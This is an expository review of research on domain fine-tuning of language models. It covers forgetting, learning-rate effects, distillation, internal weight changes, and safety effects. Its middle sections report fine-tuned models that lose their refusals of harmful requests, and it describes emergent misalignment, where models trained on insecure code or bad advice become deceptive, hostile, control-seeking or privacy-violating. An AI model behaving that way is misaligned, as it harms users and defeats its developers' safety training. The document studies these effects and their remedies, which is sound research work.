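At the larger learning rate, TALR recovered 12 points of general ability and lowered clinical calculation accuracy by less than 2 points. Lowering the learning rate instead recovered 31 points, with only a slightly larger drop in clinical accuracy. Adding TALR at the smaller rate reduced clinical accuracy by more than it improved general ability. Most developers should therefore try a smaller learning rate first, as Lin and colleagues recommend.

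LoRA averaged only 18.1% on clinical calculation at the smaller learning rate and 26.6% at the larger one. These results probably understate what LoRA can do, because Lin and colleagues used the same two rates for it as for full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a much larger one. Gemma's general score with LoRA is also exactly 12.41 at both rates, which looks like a mistake.

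### Learning from a specialised copy

Li and colleagues' own method takes longer but keeps most of the gain. It first trains a copy of the starting model on the field's data to act as a teacher. Unlike TALR, it gives hard tokens extra weight, because they show what the starting model hasn't learned. In the warfarin example, an additional loss term would weight "paracetamol" at 1.46, "Suggest" at 0.91 and "instead" at 0.63. A penalty discourages the teacher from favouring tokens to which the starting model gives almost no probability. This penalty resembles the self-distillation penalty described earlier but applies only to the teacher.

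A second copy of the starting model, the student, then writes its own answers to the training questions. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. In the revenue question, after the student subtracted 80 from 100, the starting model gave stopping a probability of 0.61 and a division 0.17. The teacher gave the division 0.68, so the student learned to continue with the division instead of stopping too early.

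| Task | Task score: SFT | Task score: student | General score: start | General score: SFT | General score: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| MedMCQA | 75.8 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| CaseHOLD | 82.0 | 80.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 58.4 |

The student lost about 2 points on each task and regained about 5 on the general tests. Most of the recovery seems to come from training on its own answers. On FinQA, a student whose teacher was trained only with ordinary SFT scored 53.6 on the general tests, 3.2 points above SFT alone, and using the special teacher added another 1.6. The procedure took 1.7 times as much computing time as SFT.

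A teacher model can't correct every mistake a student model makes. When a question asked by how many percentage points a profit margin had risen if it went from 12% to 15%, the student began by dividing, and no later token could turn the division into a subtraction. Learning also fails if the teacher is penalised too strongly for departing from the starting model. In one test, the starting model favoured a common but wrong answer about a drug interaction, and a teacher kept close to that model never learned the right one.

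Li and colleagues do not report testing smaller learning rates. They trained the teacher at 0.00002, twenty times the rate that worked well for Lin and colleagues, so plain SFT at a lower rate might have recovered much of the same loss with less work.

### The starting model

Most of these experiments began with models that already followed instructions. Such a model starts with more ability than a base model, so it can lose more in further training. Zeng and Huang's statistics models, described earlier, are an example. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, their base model scored 29.9% and rose to 33.9% after continued pre-training and SFT, or 36.5% with a general instruction stage in between. The instruction-tuned version started at 64.4% and fell to between 50.8% and 58.5% in all eight versions of their SFT.

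The instruction-tuned model was still far ahead after these losses. The base model's continued pre-training is unlikely to explain the gap, because on its own it changed the mathematics score by less than half a point.

One of the eight versions was trained only on GSM8K's training problems, for a single pass. Its score on GSM8K's test problems fell from 64.4% to 55.1%. Meta's post-training had probably taught the model to work through such problems more carefully than the dataset's short solutions do, and the new examples replaced that approach with a worse one. A developer can't assume that more training on a task will improve a model that is already good at it.

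Zeng and Huang recovered some of the loss with preference training, which raised one version from 54.6% to 59.0% on GSM8K without lowering its statistics score. They then trained that model further on statistics questions and answers. A full pass through the data lowered its GSM8K score by 2.7 points. A run of 150 steps that also trained fewer weights barely lowered the score, but neither run improved the model's result on the statistics exam.

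## Effects of narrow training on refusals and general conduct

Training a model on one field can change how it behaves outside that field. Developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help poisoning someone, and fine-tuning on harmless data often makes them refuse fewer of these requests. The size of the change varies greatly between models and tests. When the training answers are harmful, as with insecure code or bad medical advice, a model can also start giving hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

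### Fewer refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca or Dolly, a similar public collection of instructions and answers. They tested each model before and after this training on 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, in 11 categories such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5.

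| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

In collections like these, the assistant nearly always does what the user asks, so training reinforces compliance thousands of times and refusal hardly ever. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that helpfulness and refusal conflict. *DataShield* (2026) favours the idea that models become too compliant. After harmless fine-tuning, the models it examined still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally but had a stronger tendency to comply.

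Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that smaller training steps protect general skills. People can also deliberately remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on very little data.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one epoch of fine-tuning on Dolly also made the answers of three newer models substantially more harmful: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

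### Medical, legal and financial data

In *RefusalGuard* (2026), the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests, depending on the test, after fine-tuning on MedQA's exam questions. When fine-tuned instead on OpenOrca, a general instruction collection, it refused 61% to 66%, so the medical content doesn't seem to have caused the low refusal rates.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found much smaller changes. He fine-tuned small instruction-tuned models with LoRA on medical, legal or financial questions, then gave them 200 harmful requests. The table shows the share of these requests that each model did not refuse, averaged over three runs.

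| Model | Before | After medicine | After law | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The average rise was just under 4 points. A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests before the training, so its refusal rate could not fall. Paramkusham's adapters changed only the attention layers, which may have limited the effect, but his models and tests also differed from those in *RefusalGuard*.

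After legal training, the share of requests that Llama did not refuse was 10.2%, once a counting error was corrected. The first version of the paper had put it at 70.2% and reported a collapse in refusals. The program that counted refusals searched for phrases such as "I can't", and it missed those written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama often used after the training.

The same training had mixed effects on how the models handled common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, Gemma's score fell from 53.1% to 46.2% after medical training, while Llama's rose from 43.4% to 45.6% after legal training.

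Tests that use general harmful requests may also miss dangers specific to a field. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five published specialist models on 100 general harmful requests and on separate sets of requests for each field. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Specialist | General harmful requests | Harmful requests in its own field |
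|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 71.8% |

A developer who ran only the general test would have passed four of the five models. However, Chhabra and colleagues give no results for the starting models, which may have complied with many of the same requests. In *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety test for finance, medicine and law, legal models often failed by treating an unethical request as a client's problem and offering workarounds or litigation strategies.

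### Specialists compared with their general counterparts

Comparisons of medical models with general models give conflicting results on safety. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Many were phrased like real clinical or educational queries. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was unsafe.

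| Model | Type | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct Medical Finetuned | Medical | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Medical | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | General | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | Medical | 22.6% |

One Llama model specialised for medicine stayed close to the general model, so medical training evidently need not do much harm. OpenBioLLM started from the base version of Llama 3 and never had Meta's safety training, so its score is not good evidence of lost safety. The same caution applies to any specialist built from a base model.

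In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions, such as pushing a patient out of bed or ignoring an emergency alarm, to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts. On average, the medical models were 3.4 points safer, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.451).

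The UltraMedical models were among the safer ones in the robot study, the opposite of their result in Li and colleagues' test. The difference may come from how safe their general counterparts were in each test. Llama 3.1 gave very few unsafe answers to the dangerous medical questions, so a specialised model could easily do worse. But every Llama model in the robot study violated medical ethics on more than 60% of the harmful instructions, so medical training had much less room to make them worse. A hospital therefore has to test a specialised model in the role it will have, because refusing harmful requests in a chat is weak evidence that the model will refuse harmful robot commands.

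Results in Japanese suggest that medical training makes models less safe. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety over several turns of conversation, Qwen3 8B scored 5.60 for safety and the medical model made from it scored 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter pair.

### When the safety score is wrong

Fine-tuning can change the form of a model's answers so much that a safety test no longer works. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, gave them 1,840 unsafe requests, and used an AI judge, Llama Guard, to label the responses.

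Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful responses appeared to rise from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions. However, Qwen models trained this way often replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Medical exam questions also have letters as answers, so some of the lost refusals reported in *RefusalGuard* could have the same cause.

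Where the answers stayed readable, training on harmless data sometimes made a model safer. Qwen3 4B's rate of harmful responses fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. The results also depended on the test, since the same training made Llama 3.1 8B look safer on one set of requests and less safe on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that even trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could noticeably alter the results. A change of a few points on one test is therefore weak evidence, while a jump as large as GPT-3.5's, from 5.5% to 31.8%, is stronger.

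### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals because the model volunteers harmful content that the user did not ask for. Betley, Tan and colleagues first described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the requests had not asked for. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming.

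*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the experiment's two controls. One set of models was trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. Neither set showed the same broad misalignment, so training on code, even insecure code, was not enough to cause it.

The test questions are open-ended, and some are as simple as "I am bored". *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 56 questions, 8 of them free-form and 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows Betley and colleagues in counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition keeps meaningless replies, such as the single letters above, from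 counting as misaligned.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes datasets of 6,000 questions each in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, with answers that were either obviously or subtly wrong. Training on any set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for developers to find. In one financial dataset, for example, the assistant recommends investing an emergency fund in volatile assets.

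How a model misbehaves after narrow training also depends on the data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

### What predicts the effect

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other material. They looked for features of the training run, the model before fine-tuning and the data that predicted emergent misalignment.

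Models that learned the bad financial advice better usually behaved worse on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. On 24 questions from a harmfulness test, one run scored 14 points higher for alignment than another despite having a lower training loss. On all 320 questions, the largest such gap was only 1.5 points, so the apparent exceptions were mostly noise.

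The pre-trained model's scores were a weaker predictor. Questions it answered badly were somewhat more likely to get bad answers after the narrow training, with an average correlation of about 0.30 on the two larger question sets. Its scores therefore account for roughly 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation between questions.

The team also built two datasets from chemistry questions posted online, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. This could partly reflect style, because the alignment score also depends on how coherent an answer is. A model that had learned to write like a forum user could lose points without becoming hostile.

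### Why a bad lesson spreads and a new fact does not

Thousands of pieces of reckless financial advice share a tendency, so a single shift towards recklessness makes all of them more probable. Each new fact, however, needs its own change to the weights. Training a model to place the invented town of Bergadena in Greece doesn't help it predict where the next invented town is.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on reckless answers to questions about money, and the key word in each answer starts with a probability of 0.05. Raising that probability to 0.4 cuts the loss on the word from 3.0 to 0.9, whether the model becomes reckless in general or only about money. The training set contains no questions on other topics, so the loss does not penalise reckless answers about medicine or relationships.

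This explains why it is possible for the lesson to spread, but not why it actually does. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment was easier to learn and more stable than narrow misalignment. *Persona Features* proposes that a model learns many kinds of character from human writing, and that training on bad advice makes it write more like the toxic ones. A model that already has such a character available needs only a small change to adopt it everywhere.

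*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow training erodes the model's earlier alignment rather than teaching it to be bad.

Betley and colleagues' controls suggest that erosion is not the whole explanation. Training on secure code is just as narrow as training on insecure code and should erode earlier training about as much, but it did not have the same effect. The educational examples also contain insecure code, but the user has asked for it, so the answers don't suggest an assistant that harms its users. The persona account predicts this difference.

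The chemistry results fit erosion better, because training on good answers should not bring out a toxic character. Both processes may contribute, in proportions that depend on the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the evidence for the two accounts comes from different data, models and training methods, so researchers have not yet tested the accounts directly against each other.

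### How much this matters for ordinary specialists

Nearly every answer in these experiments' datasets is bad in the same way, whereas a well-meaning developer's dataset, such as a hospital's, might contain a few outdated doses among thousands of sound answers. The experiments therefore can't show whether a few errors would affect a model's behaviour beyond the errors themselves.

The effect also depends on what users ask and how they ask it. Zhang and colleagues found that models nearly always gave worse answers to the original test questions in plain form than in other formats. Models trained on risky financial advice averaged 68 out of 100 for harmlessness on 200 everyday questions, compared with 22 on the 320 questions from the harmfulness test. Lost refusals may partly explain the lower score if the test questions invited harmful answers. A medical assistant with this problem could seem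 normal in most conversations and still give dangerous answers in some.

### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy for lost refusals is to mix safety examples into the training data. Qi and colleagues added harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the Alpaca dataset and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 again.

| Safety examples added | Responses with the highest harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% |
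| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

Even the best mixture left the model well above its original 5.5%, and increasing the safety examples from 500 to 1,000 didn't help. Qi and colleagues did not measure how the safety examples affected performance on a specialised task.

Adding safety data to domain fine-tuning can make models refuse fewer harmful requests. Paramkusham mixed domain data with answers that people had preferred in a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The share of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama did not refuse was almost 10 percentage points higher on average than after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the preferred answers were helpful replies, not refusals, so they probably taught the models to comply. Training Gemma on preferred answers alone raised the share it did not refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%.

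The outcome also varied widely between runs. Three Gemma runs on the same financial data, differing only in their random seed, failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the requests, so testing only the first run would have made the method look safe.

Chhabra and colleagues repair a fine-tuned model without retraining it. They take a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal in the starting model and edit the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen that pattern. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0% in the Gemma finance model, tested on financial requests, and from 28.8% to 11.6% in the Llama 2 medical model, tested on medical ones. Scores on two medical tests did not change, and scores on the legal and financial tests moved by no more than about 3 points. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 points. The team had to tune the strength of the edit for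 each model, so another developer may not get such a good trade-off on the first try.

SafeLoRA compares the weights of the base and aligned models to find the directions in which alignment training moved the weights. It then adjusts fine-tuning changes that stray too far from those directions. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, its effects on safety and accuracy depended on the task. After mathematics training, the most accurate SafeLoRA version cut harmful responses from 6.9% to 3.2% and lost less than a point of accuracy. After science training, the safest version cut harmful responses only from 3.6% to 3.3% and lost 6 points of accuracy.

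It is hard to say which remedy is best, because researchers typically test each one on their own damaged model with their own judge (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026). *SafeTune* counts more than thirty repair methods and provides software that runs many of them under the same conditions. The software also scores refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests separately, so that a model can't look safe by refusing everything.

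Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that found several ways to quickly realign a model with emergent misalignment. Mixing good answers from other fields into the training data should also help in principle, because the loss would then penalise reckless answers in those fields. This would not correct bad advice in the specialised field itself, where the developer would still have to find and remove the wrong answers, including the subtle ones.

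## Measurements of how much the model changes inside

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights and internal activity very little. Many researchers take this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which the measurements partly support. But a small internal change can have a large effect on the model's answers, and some of the most striking results reflect the format of the answers more than the model's knowledge.

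### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training. Alignment, their word for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write in many styles, including that of a knowledgeable helper, and later training makes it use that one.

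If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough, and people did rate the model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples highly. Adding 30 written conversations to those examples made the model much better at dialogue, and so few are unlikely to have taught it to converse from nothing. But this evidence is indirect, because better answers don't show where the model got the knowledge in them.

### Which tokens change

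Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an instruction-tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where the tuned model's choice came among the base model's possible next tokens, ranked by probability. The table gives the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

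| Base model's ranking of the tuned model's token | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

Most of the tuned model's tokens that the base model ranked fourth or lower were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals, such as "sorry". In one example, the base model ranked the correct answer, "Chihuahua", first, along with the details of the dog's weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

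Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the answers comes mainly from the base model. They then tried to get good answers from base models without further training by putting general instructions and three example answers in the prompt. In their ratings, these answers matched or beat those of the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

The token comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model is given the tuned model's answer so far. Suppose someone asks whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen, and the base model would say "Yes" but the tuned model says "No because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin". Once "No" is in the text, the base model may agree with every later word. If it does, and each word is one token, the models agree on 12 of 13 tokens, or 92%, even though they would give the patient opposite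 advice.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested how much such rare differences matter. It compared a 32-billion-weight base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. But when the base model wrote solutions with a small share of the tokens taken from a trained version, it recovered the gains from training. Putting a similarly small share of the base model's tokens into the trained version's solutions removed the gains.

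Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and the changes occurred throughout the answer instead of mainly near the start. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to mathematics and reasoning problems and also found that supervised fine-tuning changed the base model's choices more than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on long solutions may therefore change a larger share of tokens than the small share found in Llama 2's chat answers.

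A model may have learned new knowledge even if only a small share of its tokens change. *ADEPT* (2025) applied the same ranking method to models adapted by continued pre-training, which is meant to add knowledge. It reports that the models' token choices were disrupted very little and that the models learned the new material effectively. A medical answer consists mostly of ordinary English, so a model could learn a new dose and change only one token in fifty.

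### Neurons and weights in medical models

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of three medical models in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*. Two, both called Aloe, are built on the base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The third, MediPhi, is built on the instruction-tuned Phi-3.5.

The team ran 100 million tokens of medical articles through each model and recorded which neurons, the thousands of small units in each feed-forward layer, were active. Models in the same family had about the same share of neurons active at each layer, and mostly the same ones, although the team had expected the medical models to use more neurons on medical text.

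Switching off the most active 1% of neurons cut scores on medical tests by 20% on average, and switching off 5% cut them by 62.6%. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that these neurons are useful for medical tasks. But the paper gives results only for medical tests, and a model's most active neurons may be essential for any text, so this isn't evidence that the neurons hold medical knowledge.

The weights were also very similar before and after training. The team measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. It was 0.9975 for the Llama specialist and 0.9998 for the other two. These figures make the change look smaller than it is. If the overall size of the weights stays the same, the change as a share of that size is

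√(2 × (1 − similarity))

which is 7% for the Llama specialist and 2% for the others.

### Removing the medical training

A tuning vector is the difference between a specialist's weights and those of its starting model:

tuning vector = specialist's weights − starting model's weights

For example, if training moves two weights from 0.50 and −0.20 to 0.52 and −0.23, the tuning vector is (0.02, −0.03). Tanwar and colleagues subtracted each specialist model's whole tuning vector from its weights and tested the resulting models on ten sets of medical questions. They also checked whether the models answered in the required format and then stopped.

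| Model | Average score | Answer in valid format | Stopped after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 69.5% | 94.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama specialist | 72.4% | 99.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama specialist, vector removed | 25.3% | 54.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 75.2% | 99.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen specialist | 80.2% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Qwen specialist, vector removed | 74.4% | 98.6% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3.5, instruction-tuned | 78.9% | 98.4% | 64.1% |
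| MediPhi | 79.3% | 98.3% | 83.2% |
| MediPhi, vector removed | 78.9% | 98.5% | 86.1% |

Removing the vector lowered the Llama specialist's score from 72.4% to 25.3%, about what a model would get by guessing among four options. The model appeared to have lost its medical knowledge. The Qwen specialist lost only about 6 points, and MediPhi's score hardly changed.

However, subtracting the whole vector should give back the starting model, and the Llama 3 base model scored 69.5% when the team tested it directly. Identical weights can't contain the medical knowledge in one test and lack it in the other. Tanwar and colleagues prompted the models without their vectors in the same way as the specialists, which may not have suited a base model. They may also have made a mistake in the subtraction. Either way, the fall of 47 points doesn't measure how much medicine the training had taught.

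The model seems to have mainly lost the ability to answer in the required form. Only 54.7% of its answers had a valid format. It scored 10.3% on one set of four-option questions about clinical knowledge, where guessing at random would score about 25%. On BioRed, where the model classifies relationships described in medical abstracts, it scored 81.2%, slightly above the base model's 80.4%.

In one published example, the specialist explained the cause of sickle cell anaemia, but the model without its vector copied a worked example about muscle proteins from its prompt and answered that instead. A base model behaves this way when it continues a document.

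Qwen's mathematics model had a similar problem. It scored 90% on BioRed but 0.2% on MedQA's exam questions. The MedQA score is far below chance, so the model must have failed to give usable answers.

Comparing the specialists directly with general models gives a better idea of what the medical training added. Six of the ten tests were tiny. The genetics test, for instance, probably had 11 questions, because all its scores are multiples of one eleventh. The table therefore averages only the three larger multiple-choice tests, CareQA, MedMCQA and MedQA.

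| Family | Base model | Developer's instruction-tuned model | Medical specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.2% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 64.8% |

Meta's general instruction training raised the Llama score as much as the medical training did. In the Qwen family, general training produced more than half of the medical model's gain. Much of the apparent medical improvement over a base model may therefore come from learning to answer questions, though the Qwen medical model seems to have gained a little more than that.

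Tanwar and colleagues also asked whether training strengthened patterns already in the weights or added new ones. In the Llama specialist's attention layers, 75% to 97% of the change followed directions already present in the original matrices. In two of the three feed-forward matrices, only 28% of the change did. They conclude that fine-tuning adds new knowledge in the feed-forward layers, which would fit the earlier finding that training only the attention layers teaches a model almost no new facts.

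The shape of the matrices could explain the low figure, though. In Llama 3, these two matrices have 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns, so their existing directions span at most 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions, or 29%. A random change would overlap with them by about that much. For the Qwen specialist, the overlap expected by chance is 19%, and the measured overlaps are 20% and 21%. The result is therefore weak evidence about where medical knowledge goes.

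### Which layers change most

Fine-tuning doesn't affect all of a model's layers equally. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose these families because their fine-tuned versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning without preference training or reinforcement learning.

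Researchers measured how similarly the two versions of a model arranged the same set of inputs, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight model themselves, the weights in the last layers also changed most.

The last layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of next token. When Zhao and colleagues used the output of earlier layers to predict the next token, the largest model got fewer than 5% right in its first 50 layers. On text from MMLU, accuracy then rose to about 60% in the final layers. A change in how a model words its answers would appear in the final layers, so the pattern fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it would also fit a change in the facts the model states.

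The layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on GSM8K with LoRA adapters only in a middle section of layers, and 28% with adapters in every layer. Training only the last fifth of the layers worked worse than training all of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that new information joins existing knowledge in the middle layers but overwrites it in the last ones.

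These experiments may have understated the models' abilities. The 32-billion-weight model scored 32% at best, lower than the model less than a quarter of its size, although larger models are usually better at arithmetic. The team also swapped blocks of layers between base and tuned models. In the 13-billion-weight model, this changed MMLU scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, too little to show where the knowledge is. The small change fits the earlier evidence that supervised fine-tuning barely affects MMLU scores.

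### A medical model and medical jargon

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested whether a specialised model is good at its field's vocabulary. They used UltraMedical, a medical model with 8 billion weights, and the general instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 of the same size. In one test, the models read a patient's note and chose the right definition of a medical term from five. In the other, they decided whether a term in a note was jargon, meaning that a layperson was unlikely to understand it.

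| Test | Questions | Llama 3.1 | UltraMedical | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% | 20% |
| Identify jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% | 50% |

UltraMedical did worse on both, but the gap on definitions is only about 30 questions and the margins of error overlap. The larger gap came from UltraMedical labelling too many terms as jargon. Of the 368 questions that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were supposedly ordinary terms, such as "tablet" or "addiction", that it called jargon. Of the 197 that only Llama got wrong, 196 were jargon terms that it missed. The models differed in how readily they called a term jargon, which doesn't mean that UltraMedical knew less about the terms.

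The answer key may also be wrong. All the medical terms came from a collection in which experts had marked words that would be hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun then used software to find terms whose medical meaning was close to an everyday one and counted these as ordinary. When UltraMedical classified these terms as jargon, its answers may have matched the experts' judgement.

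UltraMedical was also overconfident on both tests. Its high-probability answers were right less often than their probabilities implied, while Llama's probabilities were closer to its real accuracy. This result is more convincing because the doubt about the answer key doesn't affect the definitions test. A clinic that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor for checking would miss more errors with UltraMedical than with Llama.

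Keng and Sun calculated how much each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and each feed-forward layer contributed directly to the answer. The same four components were the most accurate on the definitions test in both models. The correlation between the two models' rankings of all components was 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon, where 1 would mean the same order. Keng and Sun then adjusted how much each component counted, sharply reducing the weight of two that pushed the model towards the answer "jargon". After this change, UltraMedical's score on the jargon test rose from 53.1% to 56.1% without retraining.

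The training therefore seems to have strengthened or weakened existing components rather than created new ones. But the method counts only direct contributions, so it would miss a component that changes the answer by influencing later layers. The study also covers only one pair of models, and Keng and Sun could not separate the effect of medical data from other differences in training.

### Measuring a task by the length of a program

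Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" have hindered the debate. They propose measuring how much information someone has to add to a model before it can do a task well.

In their definition, a task consists of a range of questions and a way of scoring the answers. Its complexity at a score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score:

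C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program can use a model with weights θ

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough to get a good score from a pre-trained model.

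Suppose a program has to solve 90% of school mathematics problems, such as how many fruits three apples and two oranges make. Without a language model, the program will be very long, because it has to contain enough English, planning and arithmetic to handle any such problem. With a suitable model, it might need little more than the prompt "Solve this step by step and end with the number", which is 47 characters, or 376 bits at 8 bits per character.

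Suppose the task is to give the phone extensions of a hospital's 1,000 departments, which are four-digit numbers chosen at random. Each number takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, to specify, so the full list takes about 13,300 bits. Using a language model that has never seen the list doesn't reduce this total, because the model contains no information about the numbers.

Nobody can calculate the shortest possible program for a real task, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded each one's length and score, which gives an upper limit on the task's complexity. Some programs contained a prompt, some compressed training examples, and others adapter weights. The length doesn't include standard software libraries or the model itself.

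Very short programs sometimes raised scores substantially. Without a program, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Pre-training, by comparison, uses terabytes of text.

Getting the best score out of a pre-trained model sometimes took a much longer program. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 needed about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and 3 megabytes on IFEval, while the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes on GSM8K. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for either model, because post-training had already put most of the necessary information into the weights.

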